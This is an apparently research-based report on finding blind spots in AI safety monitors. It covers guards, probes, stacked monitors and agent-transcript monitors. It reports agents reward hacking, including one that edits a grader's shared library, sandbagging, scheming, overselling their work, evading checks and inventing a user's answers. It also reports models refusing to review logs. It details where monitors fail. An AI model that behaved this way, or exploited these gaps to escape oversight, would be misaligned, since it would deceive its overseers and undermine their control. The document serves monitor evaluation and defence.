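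The same kind of shortcut can cause false alarms. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes for five open models on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, with 70 pairs in the main set. On broad test data, the probes scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time, but this figure fell to between 70% and 86% on the pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. They blocked few of the prompts in XSTest, a standard collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so testing on XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

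Schwarz also trained probes on matched pairs for three of the models, and these probes could distinguish the two kinds of request. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original training data did not require the probes to use it. This result could help a developer who knows which pairs to collect.

Some blind spots arise because a simple probe averages its scores over the whole input. Suppose 20 harmful word-pieces score +5 each in a document where the other 1,980 score −1. The average is −0.94, close to the −1 of a completely harmless document. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and they designed a version that takes the highest score instead of the average. They also report error rates separately for nine kinds of input, four of which were absent from the training data. Any tester can break down errors this way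 with a list of the input types the monitor is likely to receive, without needing a search algorithm.

### Monitors that miss the same requests

Operators often stack monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. A shared blind spot makes their errors correlated, so together they can miss more than 1%, even if the monitors have nothing else in common.

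Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are blunt and 10% are indirect. Two monitors each miss 2% of the blunt requests and 60% of the indirect ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each monitor then misses 7.8% overall, so the usual calculation predicts that both will miss 0.6%. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.036, or 3.6%

That is six times the prediction, and nearly all of it comes from the indirect requests.

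Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. When each monitor kept its own threshold, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, and the best single monitor let through 153. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through only 116 requests when allowed that same rate. When the combined monitors could flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair let through 163 requests and all seven together let through 184, both worse than the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores helped one pair, which then let through 133.

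Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independent errors would predict, but never by more than about 13%. So the monitors were not making identical mistakes on these requests. Stacking failed mainly because each monitor missed so many of the 344 requests, and because sharing one false alarm budget forced each to use a stricter threshold.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a larger overlap in misses among monitors that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The study used 560 actions that a monitor should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Pairing one of the judges with a layer of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and the judge both missed only 1.3%, close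 to the 1.4% expected under independence.

Yang converts such figures into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share missed by all the monitors) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges come to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers, and the judge with the rules comes to about 2.1. A monitor's own accuracy says little about what it adds. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but they caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

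The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from areas they didn't target. Anyone who knows the rules could also write an action that none of them matches, and Yang didn't test against such an attacker. It is also unclear why the judges' failures overlap. Yang estimates that between 32% and 62% of the overlap comes from actions that are hard for any judge, depending on how one measures difficulty. Such shared difficulty alone can make independently built systems fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

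A tester can use the joint miss rate on each confirmed blind spot to judge how much protection a second monitor adds there. If the second monitor also misses most of those cases, it adds little, however good its overall score.

### Retraining a guard on softer wording

Karne next tried to train Qwen3Guard to depend less on wording, using 450 of the 647 requests for training and the other 197 for testing. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows recall on held-out indirect requests that the target model answers, false alarms on indirect harmless prompts and on XSTest, and average recall on 24 other benchmarks.

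| Training data | Recall, answered requests | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, XSTest | Recall, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 0.24 | 1% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 0.42 | 0% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 0.98 | 16% | 11% | 0.64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 0.89 | 1% | 9% | 0.55 |
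| The same, plus hard negatives | 0.91 | 2% | 8% | 0.44 |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts at the same three levels mostly fixed this and left recall at 0.89.

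The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are safe examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. False alarms on XSTest barely fell, and average recall on the other benchmarks dropped back to its starting level. On requests that use persuasion, recall fell from 0.36 to 0.04.

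The hard negatives backfired because they also had a distinctive style. They tend to be indirect and close to harmful subjects, much like requests that use persuasion, and all are labeled "safe". The guard learned to treat that style as a sign of safety, even when the request was harmful. When Karne added the same hard negatives to training on the original wording alone, recall on answered requests fell to 0.04, below the untrained guard's 0.24.

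Recall on the held-out requests stayed at 0.91 in the version with all three levels, so a tester who checked only those requests would have missed the damage. They are an easy test because they came from the same rewriting process as the training data. The 24 other benchmarks are better evidence that the repair works. Training on both harmful and harmless versions produced a smaller gain there, 11 points.

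Harmless requests with alarming words, again written at all three levels, made better hard negatives. Karne combined them with a penalty for changing the guard's original scores on harmless text. XSTest false alarms fell to 5% and recall on answered requests stayed at 0.88, but recall on persuasive requests was 13 points lower than without these changes. The approach also worked on Llama Guard 3, where training on both kinds of request raised recall from 0.05 to 0.91, although XSTest false alarms rose to 30%.

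### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

This repair was possible because Karne already knew what the guard was missing. To catch failures nobody has foreseen, a developer might instead flag anything that looks unlike the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to test this idea.

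Existing guards were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to be sure any failure is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, excluding seven kinds of failure. They then added detectors of unfamiliar input. The table gives recall for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

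| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard with two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
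| Familiar kinds, as in the training set | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| **Average of all eight rows** | **38.8%** | **45.7%** |

The guard caught 90.8% of the familiar failures but a much smaller share of most other kinds. Adding the detectors raised average recall on the seven unseen kinds alone from 31.3% to 39.2%. They helped a good deal with jailbreaks and scheming but hardly at all with the three kinds of failure that the guard almost always missed.

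One detector uses **Mahalanobis distance**, which measures how far a conversation's activations x lie from those of safe training conversations:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

μ is the average of the training activations, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. In effect, the formula measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 1. A conversation 10 units from the average on the first feature alone has a distance of 1, while one 5 units away on the second alone has a distance of 5.

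The other detector uses **perplexity**, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model trained on safe conversations:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word-piece before seeing it. If every word-piece had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

Feng and colleagues add a multiple of the unfamiliarity score to the guard's own score. They use the largest multiple that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of failure, so they don't need examples of unseen kinds to choose it. Mahalanobis distance alone raised the average of all eight rows to 44.8%, and perplexity alone to 43.1%.

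Both detectors can overlook errors that look familiar. Perplexity is an average, so a few strange words in a long conversation barely change it. If 10 of 500 word-pieces have a probability of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the perplexity rises only from 2 to about 2.3. That helps explain why perplexity helped little with false claims about tools, where only a small part of the text is unusual, and more with flattery, where the wording is odd throughout.

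How much Mahalanobis distance helps depends on what the guard's activations represent. In one guard that Feng and colleagues examined, familiar safe and unsafe conversations lay roughly along a line. Flattering and controlling replies fell along the same line, so measuring distance added relatively little. Similarly, a classifier that sorts cats and dogs by colour may represent a white dog much like the white cats in its training data, which would make the dog hard to detect by distance. Distance would probably miss softly worded harmful requests for the same reason, though Feng and colleagues didn't test them. Activations for the tool and code failures were far from the line, and measuring distance produced large relative gains on them, but from a starting point of almost nothing.

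Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%. The fix needs little data once someone knows that Swahili is the problem, and slice discovery on the false alarms is a good way to find that out.

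The gains also varied by model. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard from the same family that was about 20 times larger and had no detectors (36.7% against 36.0% on the same eight-row average). But the two detectors together raised the largest Gemma guard's average recall by only 0.4 points.

In a search of a monitor's logs, unfamiliarity is probably more useful as one signal among several than as a rule for blocking. Searching by unfamiliarity alone did worse than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit, but a tester could still add unfamiliarity scores to a search as a feature and use the labels to check whether the scores predict misses.

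### Verifying a whole region of a guard's representation

This testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted to prove that a guard flags every point in a region of its internal representation. They trained three guards to detect toxic text, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

The proof covers only the last step of the guard, which turns the final list of activations x into a score:

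score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each guard and drew a box around the resulting activations, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each dimension. Because σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box comes from the lowest possible sum:

lowest sum = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the lowest-scoring point in the box scores above the threshold, the guard flags everything in the box. Suppose the two dimensions have weights 2 and −1, b = 0.5, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0 to 4 in the second. The lowest sum is 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, which gives a score of 0.18. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the guard does not flag everything in the box.

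Every box failed for all three guards, even when Kezins and colleagues rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly or drew separate boxes around clusters. A failure shows that some point in the box scores below the threshold, but real text may not produce that point, because the corner of a box can be far from every activation the guard has ever computed. The researchers can't convert the point back into text to check.

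Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. A single box around all 10,000 texts was therefore certain to fail. Sorting the texts by score would have revealed the same problem and given the tester actual misses to read or wrong labels to correct. The Llama guard had caught all 100 toxic texts in an earlier test, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%.

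Even a successful certificate would cover only texts whose activations fall inside the box. In a trial with new toxic texts, a single box for Llama contained 23% of them. The certificate would also offer no guarantee for kinds of harm that were absent when the researchers drew the box.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a looser approach. They fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated how much of it lies above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distribution, which may match real text poorly. On 100 real toxic texts, at the same thresholds, GPT-2 caught 85%, Llama caught all of them and BERT caught 86%. Llama therefore did best on real text but ranked second on the certificate, and BERT's certificate figure was 31 percentage points below its result on real text.

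## Searching monitors that read agent transcripts

An AI agent's transcript can run to millions of words, so nobody can check many transcripts by hand. Getting a correct label therefore takes far more work for a transcript monitor than for a text guard.

Transcript length is also a problem for the monitor. In the tests described in *MALT* (2025), METR cut each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor knew the task. But splitting a transcript creates errors of its own. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one chunk in about 40% of harmless 50-chunk transcripts (1 − 0.99^50). A monitor that sees one chunk at a time also can't notice that an agent claimed at the end to have run a test that appears nowhere in the transcript.

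The 0-to-10 suspicion scores that METR collected were a poor measure of confidence, and a monitor's verdict can change from one run to the next. The monitor is usually a general-purpose model with a prompt, so rewording the prompt produces a different monitor, which may have different blind spots.

### What a slice of transcripts can be

In one run, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its program, and the monitor gave the run a 0. A tester could file this miss under the task (making a program faster), the step (the change was in the file the agent submitted), the length of the run, the agent's model, or the kind of misbehaviour (interfering with a measurement). Logs usually record the task, the model and the length, but a labeller has to understand the run to identify the step and the kind of misbehaviour.

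The evidence that length creates blind spots is thin. METR found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easy it is to monitor, but thinks its small set of tasks may be the reason. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested seven models as monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as the sessions grew, while the other five stayed level or improved. The average declined smoothly, a pattern that matched none of the seven, so each monitor needs to be tested separately at different session lengths.

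Finer slices soon contain too few examples. MALT covers 21 agent models and 403 tasks in 86 families, but it has only 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. A monitor that catches 87% of those cases would miss about 13, far too few to divide among 86 families.

Searching without recorded attributes requires an embedding. A single embedding of a whole transcript will probably reflect mostly the task, because one bad step among thousands barely changes it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by embedding summaries. They had 81,000 transcripts of AI auditors investigating other models. A small model described each auditor's strategy in one paragraph, and a program embedded the paragraphs, clustered them and named the clusters. The researchers then merged the clusters into 14 types. They did this to see how the auditors' strategies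 changed during training, but someone testing a monitor could use the same steps.

The request given to the summariser largely determines the slices, so asking for strategies will produce clusters of strategies. A tester looking for misses could ask the summariser what a careful reviewer might object to, but a summariser with the monitor's blind spot will leave out the bad step. If a miss has already been labelled, it's safer to embed the labeller's description of the bad step together with the few steps around it.

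### Miss rates by kind of misbehaviour

The broadest comparison by kind of misbehaviour comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases, which form 1,505 pairs. Each pair has one response that misbehaves and one that doesn't. There are three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations**, such as answering a harmful request or writing insecure code.
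- **Sycophancy and bias**, where a hint in the question leads a model to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- **Specification gaming**, where a model exploits a loophole to look successful. Two reviewers had to agree that it had done so.

Most requests and responses are tens to several thousand tokens long, so the benchmark provides little evidence about very long agent runs. The table lists the miss rate, then the false alarm rate, for four of the monitors when the prompt asked only for a verdict.

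| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

DeepSeek-V3 was much worse at telling bad responses from harmless ones in specification gaming than in sycophancy, even though it missed fewer bad responses in specification gaming. It flagged 90% of the bad responses and 65% of the harmless ones in that category, a difference of 25 points. For sycophancy, it flagged 67% and 21%, a difference of 46 points. Measured by this difference, specification gaming was the hardest category for three of the four monitors. One possible reason is that the harmless responses in this category answer requests that contain the same temptation to cheat, and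 a monitor may react to the temptation. Anyone comparing slices of transcripts should look at both error rates, because a monitor that flags nearly everything in a slice will seem to have no blind spot there. Miss rates alone would suggest that DeepSeek-V3 handles specification gaming well and that its weak spot is sycophancy.

Changing the prompt changed these figures substantially. With a few labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed 19% of safety violations instead of 49%, but its false alarm rate there rose from 29% to 54%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to quote evidence for its verdicts, its overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7% and its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a new prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other, though asking for evidence reduced both kinds for Qwen3-14B. A blind spot confirmed under one prompt may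 therefore shrink or move under another, so its record should include the full prompt.

They also tried to train a better monitor. They assembled 153,581 examples of misbehaviour that is fairly easy to produce, along with harmless examples, and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on all or part of them. Training on insecure code cut the miss rate on insecure code from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms. But the miss rate on specification gaming in coding tasks, which the training data didn't cover, rose from 49% to 86%. Training on the whole collection also raised that miss rate, to 70%.

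Their results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, help explain what happened. Before training, it flagged 57% of the gaming cases in code and 47% of the harmless ones, a difference of 10 points. After training on insecure code, it flagged 10% and 1%, a difference of 9 points. Its ability to recognise gaming was poor from the start and hardly changed, but it raised far fewer flags in that category. An operator who watched only the false alarm rate might have taken its fall from 47% to 1% as an improvement.

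### Newer monitors on METR's transcripts

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's MALT tests in October with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR's best results a year earlier, at the same false alarm rate, were 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging.

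The gain on reward hacking may not come from newer models. GPT-5 was METR's best monitor in 2025, at 87%, and OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the rerun, reports 98% for GPT-5 this time. If the same model improved that much, something else must have changed, perhaps the choice of transcripts.

Every monitor caught one blatant case, in which an agent running on OpenAI's o3 noticed that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the library so that every submission would pass. The agent also wrote in its reasoning that this would give it a perfect score. Hall and Thompson describe the reward hacking that monitors missed as trickier. These misses are more useful to a tester, but when monitors catch nearly everything in a small collection, there are too few misses to form a slice.

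There are more misses to study for sandbagging, roughly one case in five, but METR produced most of the sandbagging cases by instructing models to underperform, and it warns that they are often obvious. METR also found that hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor had little effect on detection of reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect, and some sandbagging left no trace outside the reasoning. Monitors for agents whose reasoning is unavailable should therefore be tested separately.

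Some monitors return no verdict. Hall and Thompson wanted to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to review the logs under METR's prompt. In *How good are slop vestigators*, a test of models as investigators, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request, and Opus 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through five of its six runs. (Opus 5 still had the best average score, 51.5%, based mostly on how many of the known findings a model reported.) If an operator's software treats a refusal as "no flag", every refused transcript passes. A tester should check whether refusals concentrate on particular kinds of transcript, and should record which model produced each verdict.

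### What the base rate does to the flags

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 agent sessions, 0.1% of them bad, through a monitor that catches 95% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags (about 2%) are real. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each flag, checking them all will take about 1,700 hours. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

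OpenTools reports a lower ratio from the rerun, with 3 false alarms for every 2 real catches. At the error rates in the table, that ratio would require misbehaviour in about 3.4% of sessions. The ratio may therefore be realistic for agents that cheat often, but far too optimistic for rare and serious sabotage.

Finding misses by reading random sessions that the monitor passed would be about as slow as it was for the hate-speech filter, because only about one in 19,000 is a miss.

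Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't suited to catching nearly every case of misbehaviour but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. But the estimates are useful only when misbehaviour is fairly common. In the example, an operator who believes the false alarm rate is 5% when it is 5.1% would estimate that 0.21% of sessions are bad, about twice the true figure.

### When no single transcript settles the question

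Xu studies cases where, unlike those above, the transcript doesn't contain the answer the monitor needs. For example, an assistant that serves many customers might tell one of them, "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." If this is another customer's address, the assistant has leaked private data, but the transcript would look the same either way. To find out, one has to rerun the request with different data in the other customers' accounts and see whether the answer changes. Sandbagging and behaving well only when watched are similar, because identifying them also requires comparing what the model did with what it would have done if it were trying or if no one were watching.

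Xu gives an exact limit for any monitor that reads one transcript at a time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions that it approves, so guessing gives 50%. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the possible transcripts when the system behaves properly, and P₁ their probabilities when it doesn't. If A is the set of transcripts that the monitor approves, then

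balanced accuracy = ½ × [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any set A. It is 0 if the two kinds of session produce identical transcripts and 1 if they never produce the same one. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Suppose 30% of leaks contain something that never appears in a clean session and the other 70% look just like clean sessions. The total variation distance (TV) between leaks and clean sessions is then 0.3, and no monitor can exceed 65% accuracy, however capable it is. Xu calls the gap between this limit and a monitor's actual accuracy the "oversight gap".

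To measure the gap, Xu needed sessions with a known TV. Each test session includes a personal detail, such as an address, drawn from a pool of four equally plausible values. When a coin toss decides which value belongs to the customer and which to someone else, the transcript contains no clue and TV is 0. Xu then replaced some of the leaked values with the wrong type of detail, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. TV equals the share of leaks with such a mismatch.

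Nine language models scored about 50% at TV = 0, which is the best possible result. At TV = 1, where every leak is a visible mismatch and a 20-line program scores 100%, the models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current ones. Newer monitors may do better at TV = 1, but the 50% limit at TV = 0 applies to any model.

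Most of the shortfall arose because the monitors weren't told what to check. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At TV = 0, the same instruction made no difference, as the formula requires. A better prompt can therefore largely repair this kind of blind spot. Testers can also sort misses by checking whether a simple program or a more specific prompt catches them. If either does, the evidence was in the transcript.

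If nothing catches it, the monitor may need to run a second time. Xu tested this separately at TV = 0, with and without a rule telling the monitor to compare the stated values and block if they differ.

| What the monitor had | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The transcript and an actual second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The transcript and the customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

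In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random from the pool, because models usually repeated the value they had just seen. When Xu offered "cannot verify" as an answer to questions that nobody could have settled, the models chose it only 12.6% of the time.

Comparing runs can introduce new blind spots. When leaks could also appear in passing remarks, monitors told to compare only the requested detail caught 1.4% of the leaks in remarks. Monitors told to block on any difference caught 90.4% of them, but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because a language model rarely words the same answer the same way twice. Success at detecting one property also doesn't carry over to another. When comparing two runs, GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties at spotting leaks but only 50%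 at spotting sycophancy.

Slice discovery on single transcripts therefore can't isolate errors of this kind, because the missed leaks and the clean sessions have the same features. The tester can still find a slice in which the monitor is guessing, such as "sessions that state personal details", but has to get the correct labels from second runs. Similarly, METR thinks sandbagging may show up only when someone compares an agent's performance across tasks. Sometimes the evidence is spread across a series of transcripts. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over many code changes. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

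### A benchmark that two AI judges wrongly approved

In Xu's first version of this test, a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values, without recognising leaks. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be put in order, the other customer's value was the larger, higher or later one. If neither direction were favoured, a split that uneven would happen about 3 times in 100,000. Xu had asked two leading language models whether a single transcript could give the answer away, and both approved all 40 kinds of detail without raising a concern.

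Three of Xu's findings no longer held after the repair. For example, monitors that had the customer's true record but no rule had appeared to score 90%, but their corrected score is 68.2%, as shown in the table. One model had scored 50% and seemed impossible to improve, but it reached 79% after the repair.

Matched pairs of transcripts built to confirm a blind spot can differ in a consistent way unrelated to the misbehaviour, even if a language model has checked that each pair looks plausible. Before running the monitor on any of them, a tester should count how often the harmful version is longer, comes later or has more commands.

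### Surfacing candidates in real coding sessions

Benchmarks contain the kinds of misbehaviour that their builders thought of. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce instead examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its own work. Its researchers first read individual sessions, then picked two patterns to measure. One was overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other was evading checks, where the agent weakens or skips a review of its work without permission.

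The researchers tried their written criteria for each pattern on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading the cases the judge model had marked as severe. Next, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue that each severe case was innocent and then decide whether the original verdict should stand. They read the disagreements and revised the criteria again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge. For each session, it recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether it was severe, and whether the verdict was a "tough call", meaning that repeated judgements would split about evenly.

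| | Severe evasion of checks | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent invented a choice for each one, saved these choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from.

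The study measured agents rather than a monitor already in use, but the same procedure could find a monitor's misses if a tester ran it only on sessions the monitor had passed. On SWE-chat, the judge reduced 4,990 sessions to about 95 severe cases of evasion, few enough for a person to read. The "tough call" mark would also help, because it directly records whether the judge was in doubt. A tester might start with sessions that the monitor passed but the judge flagged without marking as tough calls.

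Transluce used the sceptical second model to reject weak accusations, but finding misses also requires a model to argue that something went wrong in sessions judged clean. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it could produce many false accusations.

Two limits of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also apply here. First, almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, whose sessions had explicit review rules for agents to break. A clustering program would probably return that user's project as a slice, although "sessions with written review rules" is the more general description. A tester should count users as well as sessions before naming a slice. Second, omissions were much harder to detect than actions. To establish that an agent never ran a required review, the judge has to check the entire transcript. A monitor that reads in chunks is also weakest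 at this kind of check, so omissions are a good first guess at a blind spot that monitor and judge share.

### Which searches carry over

Searching recorded attributes needs the fewest changes, because agent logs already contain the task, model, tools and length, and the method works with plain right-or-wrong verdicts. The one necessary adjustment is to count misses instead of using log loss, which is infinite if a monitor gives a bad run a 0 and the tester reads this as a probability of zero. A bandit search over existing groups, such as task types, also needs only right-or-wrong labels. The main limit on both methods is how few transcripts people can label.

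Methods that search an embedding, such as Domino, could work on summaries of the transcripts. PlaneSpot also uses confidence to separate groups, but confidence won't help much if nearly every score is 0 or 10. The tester could instead run the monitor repeatedly and use the share of runs that return "safe", but ten runs on every long transcript may cost more than the labels.

Some methods have no clear counterpart for monitors that read transcripts. InfEmbed traces errors to training examples, but a prompted monitor has no training set for its task. Distance-based detectors of unfamiliar input need the monitor's activations, which an operator who rents a model from another company usually can't see.

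Writing new cases is possible but slow. A tester can change one sentence in a short message and leave the rest alone, but if they change one step in a transcript, the later steps no longer make sense, because the agent would have seen different results and acted differently. The agent has to continue from the changed step, and the new transcript then differs from the original in many ways. Getting an agent to misbehave can also be difficult. METR found that prompting models to hack their rewards did not work very well.

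Only a few simple searches, like those METR used to build MALT, have direct evidence behind them. Odd scores are an especially useful signal because they come from the task's result and don't depend on how the agent described its work. No published work seems to have tested slice discovery, bandit searches or the other methods on a transcript monitor.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because a tester can plant a blind spot by prompting the monitor to treat one kind of misbehaviour as acceptable. The tester could then see which methods find it. MALT's 1,505 prompted runs include several kinds of sabotage and would provide enough labelled cases to start, although most are more obvious than the misbehaviour operators worry about.

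## Deciding when to stop and acting on what was found

A tester who keeps labelling may always find another blind spot, so most searches stop when the budget runs out. Someone then has to interpret the results, which is hardest when the tester found no blind spots.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 records at random from those that a monitor passed, labels them all and finds no misses. If a share p of the passed records are misses, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the tester can be 95% confident that misses make up less than 0.1% of passed records. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

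upper limit = 3 / number of records checked

This limit is a share of the passed records, but operators usually want the miss rate, which is the share of harmful records that the monitor passed. Suppose the monitor passed a million records last month, and reviewers confirmed that 400 of the records it flagged were harmful. A limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 misses, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 71% (1,000 / 1,400). To show that the miss rate is below 10%, the tester would have to rule out more than 44 misses in the million, which means reviewing about 68,000 passed records and finding no misses.

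If harm is rarer than the limit, a clean sample provides almost no evidence about the miss rate. When one record in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 records will be clean about 74% of the time even if the monitor misses every harmful record.

The rule of three also requires random sampling. A bandit search that labels 3,000 records and finds nothing doesn't justify a limit of 0.1%, because it doesn't pick records at random. If the tester samples at random within one region, such as messages in Spanish, the limit applies only to that region.

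Labelling mistakes also weaken the limit. If the labeller recognises only half of the misses, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The tester also has to fix the sample size in advance and accept the result. One miss in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and a tester who discards that sample and keeps drawing new ones until one shows no misses has shown very little.

Even 3,000 labels may be too expensive for transcript monitors. They would cost about $900,000 at the rate used in METR's investigation at OpenAI, which was roughly $300 per transcript.

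### Estimating what remains

Errors that a search did find can help the tester estimate what it left behind. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the blind spots that turned up only once:

share of further errors from new blind spots ≈ blind spots seen exactly once / confirmed errors

Suppose a tester has confirmed 100 errors and sorted them by blind spot, and 30 of them are the only error found from their blind spot. About 30% of further errors will then come from blind spots the tester hasn't seen yet. To see why, suppose the tester removes one of the 100 errors at random and treats it as the next find. It would look new only if it were the only one from its blind spot, which is true of 30 of the 100.

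The same figure implies that about 30% of the errors would remain even if the developer perfectly fixed every blind spot found so far.

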